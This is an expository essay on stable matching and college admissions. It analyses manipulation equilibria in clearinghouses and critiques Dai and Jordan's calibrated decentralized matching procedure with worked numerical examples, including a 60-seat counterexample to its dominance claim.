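Both states have the same unique stable matching, which pairs f1 with w1, f2 with w2 and f3 with w3. So workers know which matching is stable even though they are unsure about f2's preferences. If firms propose and everyone reports truthfully, w1 and w2 each get a job worth 2 and w3 gets a job worth 1.

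Suppose instead that w1 and w3 both leave f1 off their lists.

1. Firm f1 makes offers to w1 and w3, who refuse it. It turns to w2, who likes it best and gives up f2.
2. In state 1, f2 turns to w1, who accepts. Worker w3 stays with f3.
3. In state 2, f2 turns to w3, who gives up f3. After a refusal from w2, f3 ends up with w1.

Workers w1 and w3 each get 5 in one state and 1 in the other, an average of 3. Either could get f1 for certain by putting it back on her list, but f1 is worth only 2 to her, so neither wants to and this is an equilibrium. The matching is unstable in both states, because the worker who ends up with f3 prefers f1, and f1 prefers her to w2.

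If w1 knew that state 1 held, she would still be willing to drop f1 as long as w3 did too. But w3 would then know that she would end up with f3, and would put f1 back on her list. Because they don't know the state, both remain willing to take the risk.

The example also shows that Roth and Rothblum's advice depends on the worker's ignorance being symmetric. If w1 drops f1 from the middle of her list, she can still match with f3. If she truncates her list to f2 alone, she gets either 5 or nothing, an average of 2.5. No truncation is among her best reports here, although under complete information at least one always is.

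Few people are needed to create such equilibria. Fernandez and colleagues begin with markets in which one can repeatedly find and remove a firm and a worker who rank each other first among those left. Such a market has a single stable matching. They prove that if it has equal numbers of firms and workers, with at least two of each, adding one firm, one worker and a second state can create an unstable equilibrium in which at most three workers lie.

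The effects can reach most of the market. If n firms all rank the workers alike and n workers all rank the firms alike, adding k firms and k workers with suitable preferences creates an equilibrium in which n − k − 1 of the original workers each get a firm k places higher on their list than their stable partner. With n = 1,000 and k = 50, 949 workers benefit in this way.

Workers cannot gain from false reports when all firms rank them alike in each state. Every firm still looking for a worker then approaches the same one at the same time, so each worker chooses only once, and a false report can only lose her the firm she would have chosen. The stable matching is then the only equilibrium outcome. This result does not cover the previous example, where the newcomers break the agreement among firms.

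The theorem of Ehlers and Massó is consistent with all of this, because it concerns whether honesty is an equilibrium, not whether it is the only one. They noted that others exist. For instance, if everyone declares everybody else unacceptable, nobody can gain by changing their own list. Ehlers and Massó set such equilibria aside because reaching them would take an implausible amount of coordination in a large market. The equilibria of Fernandez and colleagues are harder to dismiss, since they involve only a few liars and no dominated strategies, and in the three-by-three example every worker is better off on average.

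Ehlers and Massó require each strategy to be best for all utilities that fit a ranking, whereas Fernandez and colleagues fix the utilities. If w1 and w3 valued f1 at 4 instead of 2, neither would give it up for an average of 3, and the equilibrium would disappear. The equilibrium's plausibility therefore depends on how much more workers value their first choice than their second, which cannot be determined from their rankings.

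These equilibria weaken one kind of evidence for honesty. Ehlers and Massó were reassured by Roth and Peranson's finding that the lists submitted to the residency match had very few stable matchings. Honest lists would have few stable matchings in some markets, but so would certain false lists, such as those in the three-by-three example, which have only one in each state.

Having the workers propose would solve the problem in this example, because reporting truthfully would be a dominant strategy for them and the firms know the state. It would not help if the firms were the uninformed side, since the same example works with the roles exchanged.

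### When a worker's quality is private

So far each participant has known how much it values every partner. In *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes*, all firms want the most productive worker and all workers want the best firm, but only the workers know their own productivity, or type. Each worker reports a type to the clearinghouse, which assigns the highest reported type to the best firm, the second highest to the second best, and so on. A worker is therefore tempted to exaggerate her productivity.

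A lie counts as successful only if it gets the worker a better firm and no firm and worker then form a blocking pair. A firm joins a blocking pair only if it is certain that the other worker is better than its current one. Suppose the second-best of three workers claims to be the best and gets the top firm. The firm then learns her true type, but if it otherwise sees only the matching, it cannot rule out that she is the best of the three, so it keeps her and the lie succeeds.

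The clearinghouse can prevent this by announcing all the reported types. The top firm then sees that its worker's true type is below the one she reported. The model assumes that a firm that catches a lie concludes that some other worker is better than its own. It also assumes that workers never understate their types, so the third worker, who reported a type below the liar's true one, cannot be better. The firm infers that the remaining worker is better, and she is glad to leave the second-best firm for it. The second-best worker can foresee this, so she has no reason to lie. By induction, the same argument applies to every lower-ranked worker.

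The clearinghouse only needs to show each firm the reports ranked below its own worker's, since workers ranked above her already have better firms and would not leave. Hiding those lower reports can make lying profitable again.

The result depends heavily on what a firm is assumed to conclude when it catches a lie. Without that assumption, the top firm might think the liar was the best worker anyway and keep her. The result also requires firms' types to be public, because if they are private too, announcing every report is no longer enough to make honesty safe.

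## Truthful offers when a college knows its popularity

A student's latent utility is her value to a college if she enrolls, regardless of how likely she is to enroll. In a decentralized market, a college's offers are truthful, or straightforward, if every student who gets an offer has at least as high a latent utility as every student who doesn't.

This settles the order in which a college makes offers but not how many it makes. *Decentralized College Admissions* (Che and Koh, 2014) reports that the average yield of US four-year colleges, meaning the share of admitted students who enrol, fell from 49% in 2001 to 38% in 2011. A college with 1,000 seats needs about 2,040 offers to fill them at a 49% yield and about 2,630 at 38%. Making offers only to its 1,000 favourites would be just as truthful but would leave more than half its seats empty. Truthful behaviour is safe only if some list that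 follows the true ranking without skipping anyone does at least as well as any list that skips people.

### One round of offers

Dai and Jordan's model, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021, has any number of colleges, each with its own quota q. A student's latent utility to a college is v + e, where v is a score that every college sees, such as a national test result, and e is the student's fit with that college, which only that college sees, perhaps from an essay. Both v and e lie between 0 and 1, and a student's fits at different colleges are independent.

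The market runs once, in this order.

1. Chance determines how popular each college is this year, and with it what the students want.
2. Students apply to every college, because applications cost next to nothing and students can't tell how a college will judge their essays.
3. All colleges make their offers at the same time.
4. Each student accepts at most one of her offers, and the market closes.

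A number s between 0 and 1, called the state, measures a college's popularity. Suppose for now that the college knows s when it makes its offers.

Colleges make offers in only one round, so one offer can't trigger others. When f1 had two jobs to fill in the clearinghouse, its honest offer to w2 backfired because it led f2 to make an offer to w1. Here, f2 would have no second turn. Rivals' offers are already fixed when students choose, so a college can take them as given.

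Dai and Jordan argue that any college's utility function can be written as the sum of a score and a fit. The score is the average utility over all colleges, and the fit is the remainder. But fits defined this way need not be independent. If two colleges give different weight to test results, the resulting adjustments to the average are equal and opposite, so their fits are correlated. A student's chance of accepting would then depend on her fit as well as her score. That makes acceptance probabilities harder to estimate, but the argument for truthful offers holds whatever they are.

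### The chance that a student accepts

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that, for any fixed strategies of the other colleges, the probability that a student with score v accepts an offer from a college in state s is a function π(s, v). This probability doesn't depend on the college's own fit, because rivals don't see that fit and the college can't infer anything from it about theirs. For each set of rivals that might also make the student an offer, the proof calculates the chance that she prefers this college to all of them, then averages over the rivals' unknown fits.

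Dai and Jordan label the states so that π rises with s. One labelling can work for all scores only if a year that makes the college more attractive to students with one score never makes it less attractive to students with another.

With two colleges, the function has the same form as w1's chance of accepting f1 in the two-by-two market, 1 − p + rp. The chance that a student prefers college 1, now written μ instead of r, depends on college 1's state. Let σ be 1 if college 2 makes her an offer and 0 if it doesn't. College 1 can't observe σ, because it depends on her fit at college 2, so the average E[σ] over the fits she might have there takes the place of p. This gives

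π = 1 − (1 − μ)E[σ].

The formula takes for granted that she would rather attend either college than none.

To see how π varies, suppose college 2 makes offers to every student worth at least 1.2 to it, and fits are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A student with a score of 0.9 then needs a fit of at least 0.3 to get an offer, which happens with probability 0.7.

| Score | Chance of an offer from college 2 | π if μ = 0.5 | π if μ = 0.8 |
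|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Students with high scores are the least likely to accept college 1's offer, because college 2 wants them too. This tempts college 1 to pass over its favourites. More competition lowers the chance of acceptance further. Under Dai and Jordan's formula for three colleges, if the third college follows the same rule as college 2 and all three are equally popular, the chance that a student with a score of 0.9 accepts college 1 falls from 0.65 to 0.46.

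### Why the acceptance probability cancels

The college wants valuable students but has to pay for exceeding its quota. For a list of offers, Dai and Jordan define its expected payoff as

Σ(v + e)π − γ · max{Σπ − q, 0},

where both sums run over the students on the list. The first term is the expected utility of those who enrol. In the second term, Σπ is the expected number of acceptances, and the college pays a penalty γ for each expected student above its quota. The size of γ depends on what over-enrolment costs the college, but Dai and Jordan assume that it exceeds the utility of every student. Otherwise some students would be worth admitting even to a full class.

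An offer to a student who accepts with probability π adds (v + e)π to the college's expected utility and takes up π of a seat in expectation. Dividing the first by the second cancels π, so her value per seat is her latent utility, v + e.

For example, suppose one kind of student is worth 1.8 to the college and accepts with probability 0.25, while another is worth 1.2 and is certain to accept. An offer to the first kind has an expected value of 0.45, against 1.2 for the second. But the college can replace each offer to a student of the second kind with four offers to students of the first kind. On average one of the four accepts, so the expected class size stays the same, and each student who enrolls through these offers is worth 1.8 instead of 1.2.

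This is the fractional knapsack problem from computer science. If a bag has limited capacity and items can be divided, the best way to fill it is to add items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight until it is full. Here the bag is the class, an offer's weight is its acceptance probability π, and its value per unit of weight is v + e. A lower acceptance probability reduces an offer's value and weight by the same proportion.

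The cancellation depends on several assumptions. The college can make as many offers as it likes, and making an offer doesn't itself lower its payoff. Students' utilities add up, which rules out a college that needs a balanced class or a firm whose workers complement one another. Dai and Jordan leave such preferences for future work. The college also already knows each student's value to it, so it learns nothing about her quality when she accepts. If rivals' offers carried information about a student's ability, the students who accepted might on average be worse than the college had thought, and v + e would no longer be the right measure.

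### How far down the ranking to go

The contents of the knapsack can be divided, but a college can't make three-quarters of an offer to fill the last three-quarters of a seat. Finding the exact best list is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Dai and Jordan propose a cutoff rule instead.

1. Rank the applicants by v + e and go down the list, adding up their acceptance probabilities.
2. If the total reaches q exactly, stop there.
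3. If the next applicant would push the total above q, compare her expected utility with the expected penalty. Make her an offer if her expected utility is at least as large, and stop either way.

The college treats applicants with equal utility at the boundary as a group. If offers to every applicant would not fill the class, it makes everyone an offer.

Under this rule, the college sets a utility cutoff b and makes offers to students whose fit is at least b − v, where v is the student's score. A student whose score is 0.1 lower needs a fit 0.1 higher to get an offer. The college therefore weighs scores against fits exactly as in its own utility, even though students with high scores are harder to enrol.

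Theorem 3 bounds what a college can lose by following this rule instead of finding the best list. Call the applicants whose acceptance probabilities fit within the quota the short list. The loss is at most

(lowest utility on the short list) × (q − expected acceptances from the short list).

The proof relaxes the knapsack problem by letting the college make fractional offers. The college would then do best to go down the ranking until it expected exactly q acceptances, and no list of whole offers can beat this. The fractional solution improves on the short list only by filling the remaining part of a seat with the next applicant, who is worth no more than anyone on the short list, so the improvement is no greater than the bound. Step 3 of the rule chooses the better of the short list and the list with one more offer, so the college does at least as well as with the short list.

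The bound is zero if some cutoff makes the expected number of acceptances exactly q. Dai and Jordan show that this happens when there is a continuum of students and π varies continuously with the score. This is consistent with economic models of admissions in which colleges know students' aggregate preferences. Che and Koh review these models and note that colleges in them use cutoffs and have no reason to pass over sought-after students.

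With a finite number of students, the unfilled part is less than one seat unless several applicants tie at the boundary. The loss is then less than the utility of one student, however large the class. This is trivial for a college with 1,000 seats, but a college with a single seat may lose nearly all its utility. Epstein and Ma (2022), in *Selection and Ordering Policies for Hiring Pipelines via Linear Programming*, give an example of how large this loss can be for a firm that makes all its job offers at once. The firm has one position and pays a penalty of 1 for each extra hire. Candidate 1 is worth 0.1 and accepts with probability 0.1, while candidate 2 is worth 0.09 and always accepts.

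An offer to candidate 1 alone is worth 0.01, and offers to both are worth 0.01 + 0.09 − 0.1 = 0. An offer to candidate 2 alone, which skips the firm's favourite, is worth 0.09. The best truthful list therefore earns a ninth of what the firm could get, and smaller numbers in the same pattern can make that fraction arbitrarily small. Dai and Jordan's bound allows a loss of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is the most the firm could get. Their "near-optimal" refers to absolute loss, so it is a strong guarantee only when the class is worth much more than a single student.

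An example from Che and Koh shows the same difficulty with two colleges. Each has one seat and can't take a second student, so each makes a single offer. Both value student 1 at v₁ and student 2 at v₂, where v₁/2 < v₂ < v₁. Each student is equally likely to prefer either college. If one college makes an offer to student 1, the other expects only v₁/2 from making her an offer too, so it does better by making its offer to student 2.

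Scaling the example up removes the difficulty. Suppose there are 100 seats and 100 students of each kind, with a value of 1 for each stronger student and 0.8 for each weaker one, and the rival makes offers to all the stronger students. A college that avoids them makes 100 offers to the weaker students and gets a total value of 80. If it instead follows its ranking, it makes offers to all 100 stronger students, expects 50 to accept, and fills the other 50 seats with weaker students, for a total value of 50 + 40 = 90.

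### Three students and one seat

A slightly larger example shows what the result depends on. The numbers are illustrative, and neither they nor the arithmetic come from Dai and Jordan. A college has one seat and a penalty γ of 2.5, and three students have applied.

| Student | Latent utility | Acceptance probability | Expected utility of an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
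| C | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The cutoff rule starts with A and then adds B. Their acceptance probabilities add up to exactly 1, so the rule stops there and no penalty applies. The payoff is 0.45 + 1.125 = 1.575. An offer to C alone yields 1.2. Adding C to A and B raises the expected number of acceptances to 2, and the payoff falls to 2.775 − 2.5 = 0.275. The remaining lists are also worse than A and B: A and C yield 1.025, and B and C yield 0.45. Following the true ranking therefore gives the highest payoff, with no loss because the offers fill the seat exactly in expectation.

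Now suppose the college may make only one offer. C is then the best choice, although the college values her least. The limit is now on offers instead of seats, and each offer counts against it whether or not the student accepts. The acceptance probability therefore no longer cancels, and the college should rank students by (v + e)π. Epstein and Ma point out that a firm that must be certain not to exceed its k positions is in the same situation. It can safely make only k offers, so it should choose the k candidates with the highest expected utility.

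Dai and Jordan compare their procedure with a rule they call the "greedy action", which picks the students with the highest expected utility until the expected number of acceptances reaches the quota. In the example, this rule would choose C and stop, which yields 0.375 less than the true ranking. When seats are the only limit, ranking by expected utility penalizes students who are unlikely to accept too heavily, because it lowers the value of an offer to them but ignores that the offer is also expected to fill fewer seats.

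No list of offers is a dominant strategy in this example, because the best list depends on what the rivals do. If the rivals lost interest in A and B, both would be certain to accept. The college should then make an offer only to A, for a payoff of 1.8, because offers to both would yield 3.3 − 2.5 = 0.8. Following the ranking remains a good rule whatever the rivals do, but a college needs to know the acceptance probabilities to decide where to stop.

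### Expected and actual over-enrolment

Dai and Jordan's formula bases the penalty on how far expected enrollment exceeds the quota, whereas a real college's penalty depends on how many students actually enroll. In the example, the expected enrollment from A and B is one student, which fills the one seat, so the formula gives no penalty. But if they decide independently, both accept with probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and neither accepts with the same probability. When enrollment is averaged, the empty seat in one case offsets the extra student in the other.

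When the penalty depends on actual over-enrolment, the college loses 2.5 with probability 0.1875, or about 0.47 on average. This lowers the payoff from offers to A and B from 1.575 to about 1.11. An offer to C alone still yields 1.2, so it is now the better choice. The other lists also keep their values. A list with one offer can't exceed the quota. If a list includes C and someone else, C is certain to fill the seat, so every further acceptance is an extra student under either formula.

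Whether truthful offers are safe here depends on γ, the college's penalty for over-enrolment. The payoff from A and B is 1.575 − 0.1875γ, which is more than 1.2 when γ is below 2. Because γ must also exceed 1.8, the utility of the best student, truthful offers are safe only when γ is between 1.8 and 2.

The expected penalty is never smaller than the penalty on the expected number of hires, so Dai and Jordan's formula never understates a list's value. Epstein and Ma use this fact to analyze the harder problem, where the firm pays for actual extra hires. They first solve the version with the penalty on expected hires, allowing fractional offers. The solution makes offers in ranked order, by the same knapsack argument, and its payoff is an upper limit on what any policy could earn. They then work out how much a policy based on this solution loses in the harder problem.

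If every candidate is worth less than the penalty, the policy secures at least a share

1 − e^(−q)q^q/(q!τ)

of the best possible payoff with q positions, where τ is the utility of the least valued candidate it might approach, divided by the penalty. The subtracted term is roughly 0.4/(τ√q), so the share tends to 1 as q grows. In the three-student example τ is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The guarantee is then only 39% for one seat, but 93% for 100 seats and 98% for 1,000.

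The share improves because individual decisions average out. If students decide independently, the variance of the number who accept is the sum of π(1 − π) over all offers, which is at most the sum of π. For a college that expects to fill its class exactly, the sum of π is q, so the standard deviation is at most √q. The expected number of students above the quota is at most half the standard deviation, and therefore at most √q/2. This bound grows more slowly than the class, and the cost per seat is at most γ/(2√q).

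Enlarging the three-student example shows how quickly this works. Suppose each kind has as many students as there are seats. We can then compare making offers to all the A and B students with making offers to all the C students. Payoffs are per seat, and the penalty applies to actual over-enrolment.

| Seats | Offers to all A and B students | Offers to all C students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
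| 2 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.56 | 1.20 |

With two seats, the choices give almost equal payoffs, and with three, following the true ranking does better. As the class grows, the payoff from following the true ranking approaches 1.575, the value from Dai and Jordan's formula. A college could do a little better still by making slightly fewer offers than would fill the class on average.

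Epstein and Ma's simulations support the same conclusion. Truthful lists did well unless the firm had few positions and a high cost for each extra hire. In that case, the firm did better by targeting the most valuable candidates among those very likely to accept. Epstein and Ma caution that this finding depends on how they generated the candidates. They also show that ranking candidates by expected utility can do arbitrarily badly too, as can repeatedly adding the candidate who most improves the payoff, so neither is a general remedy.

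The difference between expected and actual over-enrolment may be a good reason for a small graduate programme to pass over a favourite applicant, but it hardly matters for an undergraduate college that knows its popularity. Che and Koh make the same point about large markets, where a college can fully hedge the uncertainty about individual students' preferences by making enough offers.

However, the averaging works only if students decide independently once the college's popularity is known. Che and Koh report that Yale aimed for a class of 1,335 in 1995–96 and that 1,415 students accepted. If students had decided independently, and Yale had known each one's acceptance probability and set its offers to meet the target on average, the standard deviation of the class size would have been at most √1,335, or about 37. The excess of 80 is more than twice that, which is hard to explain by chance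 in individual decisions. A more likely explanation is that Yale was more popular than it had expected, which would have raised every admitted student's chance of accepting.

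## Truthful offers when popularity is uncertain

A college learns how popular it is only after students reply, and a mistake about its popularity doesn't average out the way individual students' decisions do. Under calibrated decentralized matching (CDM), Dai and Jordan's proposed procedure, a college chooses a value for the state, treats it as correct, and makes offers down its true ranking.

### Learning acceptance probabilities

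At the end of each year, a college knows the score of every student it made an offer to, whether she accepted, and how popular the college was that year. Dai and Jordan use the college's yield as a stand-in for its popularity. The college uses T years of these records to estimate π(s, v), the probability that a student with score v accepts its offer in state s.

It does this through the log odds of acceptance, f = ln(π/(1 − π)). Let y be 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. The college chooses the function f that minimizes

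Σ[ln(1 + exp f(s, v)) − y · f(s, v)] + (Nλ/2)‖f‖²,

where the sum runs over all N past offers. The sum is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when f fits the past decisions well. The last term penalizes irregular functions, because a function that followed every past decision exactly would predict new ones badly. The college can set the weight λ by cross-validation, which means testing predictions on records left out of the estimation. The candidate functions come from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family in which similar inputs give similar outputs. A college can therefore make a prediction for a combination of score and popularity that it has never seen.

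Theorem 2 in the paper bounds the expected squared error in f by a constant times (T/ln T)^(−2r/(2r+1)), where r is at least 1 and measures the smoothness of the functions. No other method has a faster guaranteed rate. With r = 1 the exponent is −2/3, so increasing the data from 100 years to 1,000 cuts the bound by a factor of about 3.5.

T is the number of years, and each year a college observes thousands of individual decisions but only one new value of its popularity. It can therefore learn a good deal from its records about how acceptance varies with scores, but little about how it varies with popularity. The real admissions data that Dai and Jordan analyze cover 37 colleges but only three years. Yield is also an imperfect measure of popularity, since a college could raise its yield without becoming more popular by switching to applicants who were more likely to accept.

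### Choosing a working state

The college also needs to know how likely each level of popularity is. It estimates this by spreading some probability around each level it has observed.

1. For each of many values of s between 0 and 1, it draws up the list of offers it would make if it knew that s was the true state, using the cutoff rule for a known state.
2. For each s, it finds the marginal students, whom it would add to the list if s were slightly lower.
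3. It chooses the s at which offers to the marginal students would add as much to the expected penalty as to expected utility.
4. It makes offers to everyone on the list for that s.

A low working state gives a long list, because a college that expects few acceptances has to make more offers. If the true state s* is above s, the college ends up over its quota, and if s* is below s, it has empty seats. According to Theorem 4, the best working state satisfies

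Σ(v + e) · E[π(s*, v)] = γ · P(s* > s) · Σ E[π(s*, v) | s* > s],

where both sums run over the marginal students and s* varies continuously. The left side is the utility the college can expect from these students. The right side is the extra penalty, which arises only in years when the college is more popular than it assumed.

Suppose the marginal students are worth 1.4 and accept every year. The condition then becomes 1.4 = γ · P(s* > s). With a penalty of γ = 2, the college should tolerate exceeding its quota in 70% of years, and with a penalty of 14, in 10%. A simpler method, which uses the college's average popularity as the working state, ignores the penalty. In Dai and Jordan's simulations, its payoff fell quickly as the penalty rose, while CDM adapted to it.

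Theorem 5 gives another way to choose s, intended for a college that wants the highest possible payoff in its worst year.

### The claim of dominance

Theorem 6 is the paper's main claim about incentives. Dai and Jordan claim that, as the number of years of data grows without limit, CDM makes it a dominant strategy for colleges to act straightforwardly on their true preferences. Their proof has four steps.

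1. CDM makes offers in order of latent utility, so a college that uses it acts on its true preferences.
2. By Theorem 2, the estimated acceptance probabilities converge to the true ones.
3. By Theorems 4 and 5, CDM maximizes the college's expected payoff once the acceptance probabilities are right.
4. Using CDM is therefore a dominant strategy, and so colleges have an incentive to act on their true preferences.

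The first step holds by construction, but the third does not follow from the theorems it cites. Theorem 4 finds the best place to stop on the ranking by comparing the lists that the cutoff rule produces for different values of s. All of these lists follow the true ranking, so the theorem does not compare them with lists that skip people. Theorem 3 does make that comparison, but only for a college that knows its state. The proof does not cover a college that is free to choose any list but doesn't know its state.

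### A class of sixty

A numerical example, with figures invented for the purpose, shows that the omission matters. A college has 60 seats and pays a penalty of 2 for each expected student above its quota. It has two kinds of applicant:

- 100 contested students, whom rivals also want. Each is worth 1.5 and accepts with probability 0.2 in an unpopular year and 0.8 in a popular one. The two kinds of year are equally likely.
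- 100 uncontested students. Each is worth 1.4 and always accepts.

If the college knows the year is unpopular, it should make offers to all 100 contested students, expecting 20 to accept, and to 40 uncontested ones. This gives 30 + 56 = 86. If it knows the year is popular, it should make offers to 75 contested students, expecting 60 to accept, which gives 90. Both lists follow the true ranking, and no other list does better.

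If the college doesn't know which kind of year it is, the payoffs are as follows.

| Offers | Unpopular year | Popular year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 contested | 22.5 | 90 | 56.25 |
| 100 contested, 40 uncontested | 86 | 56 | 71 |
| 60 uncontested | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The best list that follows the true ranking yields 71, even if the college can stop partway through a group of students it values equally. CDM can therefore yield at most 71. The college gets 84, the most any list can yield, by making offers to 60 uncontested students and none to the 100 students it prefers.

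The acceptance probability no longer cancels, as it did when the college knew its popularity, because contested students tend to accept in the years when the college has no room for them. Suppose a college making 60 uncontested offers replaces one of them with two offers to contested students. Averaged over the two kinds of year, one of the two accepts, so the expected class size is unchanged and expected utility before any penalty rises by 0.1. But in a popular year the college now expects 60.6 students and incurs a penalty of 1.2. Half of all years are popular, so the expected penalty is 0.6 and the exchange lowers the expected payoff by 0.5.

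More data cannot remove this loss, because the college in the example already knows every probability exactly. A larger class doesn't help either, although it did when the state was known. With ten times as many seats and applicants, the loss grows from 13 to 130.

A cautious college also has no reason to follow the ranking. The ranked list with the highest worst-year payoff contains all the contested students and 25 uncontested ones. It yields 65 in either year, while offers to 60 uncontested students yield 84. The condition in Theorem 5 selects a list with 23 uncontested students instead of 25, for a worst-year payoff of 62.2. It equalizes the college's shortfall from the best ranked list for each extreme state, which minimizes the largest shortfall rather than maximizing the lowest payoff.

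Truthful offers are safe in this market if popularity varies less or the students differ more in value. With the other numbers unchanged, truthful offers are best if the contested students' acceptance probability stays between about 0.42 and 0.58. They are also best with the original probabilities if contested students are worth more than 1.76. The college should pass over its favourites only when they are slightly better than the alternatives and their acceptance is much less predictable.

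### The oracle set

Dai and Jordan themselves derive the list that maximizes the average payoff, which they call the oracle set. Let O be the set of states in which the college exceeds its quota. The college should make a student an offer if

v + e ≥ γ · P(O) · E[π | O] / E[π].

By Bayes' rule, everything after γ on the right is the probability that the college is over its quota, given that this student accepts. Her value must be at least as large as the penalty the college should expect if she accepts.

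The list of 100 contested and 40 uncontested students exceeds the quota only in popular years. An uncontested student is equally likely to accept in either kind of year, so she needs to be worth 2 × 0.5 = 1. Her value is 1.4, so she qualifies. If a contested student accepts, there is an 80% chance that the year is popular, so she needs to be worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and doesn't qualify at 1.5.

CDM's condition applies the same test to all the marginal students together. It gives the college a single threshold for everybody, an average of the marginal students' individual thresholds. The two methods agree when popularity changes every student's chance of accepting in the same proportion.

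Rivals' offers make that unlikely. Suppose again that a single rival makes offers to everyone worth at least 1.2 to it, and that fits are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let a student who has both offers prefer this college with probability 0.2 in an unpopular year and 0.8 in a popular one. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, the college exceeds its quota only in popular ones, and the penalty is 2, the oracle's thresholds are:

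| Score | π, unpopular year | π, popular year | Latent utility needed | Fit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

High scores attract rivals, so the college gives less weight to scores and more to fit in its offers than in its own utility. It makes no offer to a student with a score of 0.9 and a fit of 0.4, who is worth 1.3 to it, but does make one to a student with a score of 0.2 and a fit of 0.85, who is worth 1.05.

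Theorem 9 states that this happens when, over some range of scores, the chance of acceptance falls as the score rises, and falls less steeply in states where the college exceeds its quota than in the others. In that range, a score that is 0.1 higher makes up for a fit that is lower by less than 0.1, whereas in the true ranking it would make up for a fit exactly 0.1 lower. The college then passes over some students for others it values less, so the students it passes over have justified envy. Dai and Jordan show that the condition holds in their two-college model when the rival uses an ordinary cutoff.

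The paper therefore contains both a theorem that truthful offers are dominant and a formula for a better list that isn't truthful. Dai and Jordan reconcile the two by arguing that a college cannot estimate the oracle set from data, because the probability of being over quota depends on its rivals' strategies, which it doesn't know.

But the college doesn't need to know those strategies separately. The rivals' offers affect it only through π(s, v), and Dai and Jordan stress elsewhere in the paper that a college can learn this function from its own records. CDM already estimates π and the distribution of s, and to choose its working state it has to calculate how many acceptances occur in states above s. The same estimates are enough to compute the oracle set:

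1. The college guesses the state at which its class will be exactly full.
2. For each student, it calculates what share of her expected acceptances would occur in states above the guess.
3. It lists everyone whose latent utility is at least γ times that share.
4. If the list would leave seats empty at the guessed state, it raises the guess, which lowers every threshold and lengthens the list. If the list is too long, it lowers the guess.

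The search leads to a single answer, apart from rounding at the boundary, because a higher guess always raises expected enrolment at the guessed state. If rivals have changed their behaviour and the estimate of π is out of date, CDM has the same error.

A better defence of CDM would be statistical. The oracle requires estimates of how acceptance responds to popularity at each score, while CDM uses only an average over marginal students. With three years of data, the finer estimates might be so noisy that acting on them would do more harm than good. This may be a reason to prefer a simpler rule in practice, but it gets weaker as data accumulate, and Theorem 6 is about the limit of unlimited data.

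Dai and Jordan's companion paper on markets with several rounds is also evidence against the claim that a college can't estimate whom to target. They measure how much each student's acceptance probability varies with the state, and propose an algorithm that learns from past data to favour students whose probabilities vary less. In their model this adjustment disappears when there is only one round, but a steady acceptance probability still matters in the 60-seat example, which has only one round.

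Dai and Jordan claim only approximate incentive compatibility when the number of years is finite. They argue that CDM always follows the true ranking, that its estimates converge as fast as possible, and that its payoff is close to the best available. The first two points are correct, but they do not establish the third. Better estimates bring CDM closer to the best list that follows the true ranking, and in the example that list is still 15% worse than the best list overall.

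### Rivals who change their behaviour

The second step in the proof, convergence of the estimates, is also problematic because Theorem 1 defines π for fixed strategies of the other colleges. The records describe how students responded when rivals followed their old strategies, but a rival that adopts CDM may well make different offers.

Suppose a college and its only rival are equally popular, and the rival lowers its bar from 1.2 to 1.0. A student with a score of 0.9 now gets an offer from the rival with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7, so her chance of accepting this college's offer falls from 0.65 to 0.55. For a student with a score of 0.2, it falls from 1 to 0.9. A college that relied on its old records would enrol between 10% and 15% fewer students than it expected, although its popularity had not changed.

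So even without the problem of skipped students, the proof would show only that CDM is a best response when rivals keep behaving as they did in the data, whereas dominance requires it to be a best response to anything they might do. Dai and Jordan also report a three-college market, S4, in which it is not an equilibrium for every college to use CDM.

They support the claim of dominance with simulations. Ten colleges with five seats each compete for between 50 and 150 students, whose scores and fits are random. There are ten possible states, and the penalty is 2, 2.5 or 3. The training data contain 20 rounds of offers in each state. One college then tries three strategies while the other nine use CDM:

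- CDM itself
- a simple cutoff, which makes offers only to the five students the college values most
- the greedy action, which ranks students by expected utility

CDM gave the college the highest average payoff over 500 replications for every number of students and every penalty tested. Its advantage was particularly large when students were scarce, because a college that made only five offers then had most of them refused. CDM stayed ahead when Dai and Jordan varied the training data from 100 to 300 rounds. It also did best for a school in each tier of a larger simulation, which had 50 graduate schools in three tiers of popularity. In that simulation, the greedy action enrolled too many students because it did not account for the unknown state.

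The training data came from colleges that made offers to random numbers of students in order of latent utility, whereas the rivals in the test used CDM. CDM therefore coped with at least one change in rivals' behaviour. Dai and Jordan cite these results as evidence that CDM is better whatever other colleges do, but the rivals used CDM in every run. None used simple cutoffs, ranked students by expected utility, or avoided contested students. The college under study also never tried the oracle set. The simulations are good evidence that a college should make more offers than it has seats and should allow for uncertainty about its popularity, but they don't show whether it would gain by passing over contested favourites.

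### Targeting in equilibrium

Che and Koh examine what happens when every college responds to this incentive. In their basic model, colleges A and B each have room for a fraction κ < 1/2 of the students. Both value a student at her score v, between 0 and 1, and each incurs a penalty λ of at least 1 for every student above its capacity. The fraction of students who prefer A, written μ(s), rises with a state s that neither college knows. Events occur in the same order as in Dai and Jordan's model, with a single round of offers.

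The model has so many students that the state is the only uncertainty. For a student with no other offer, college A's expected penalty is λ times the probability that A is over capacity. If B also makes her an offer, she accepts A only if she prefers it, which is more likely in years when A is popular and over capacity. This multiplies the expected penalty per acceptance by E[μ | A over capacity]/E[μ]. Each college therefore has two thresholds. It admits everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and in between it wants a student only if its rival is unlikely to make her an offer.

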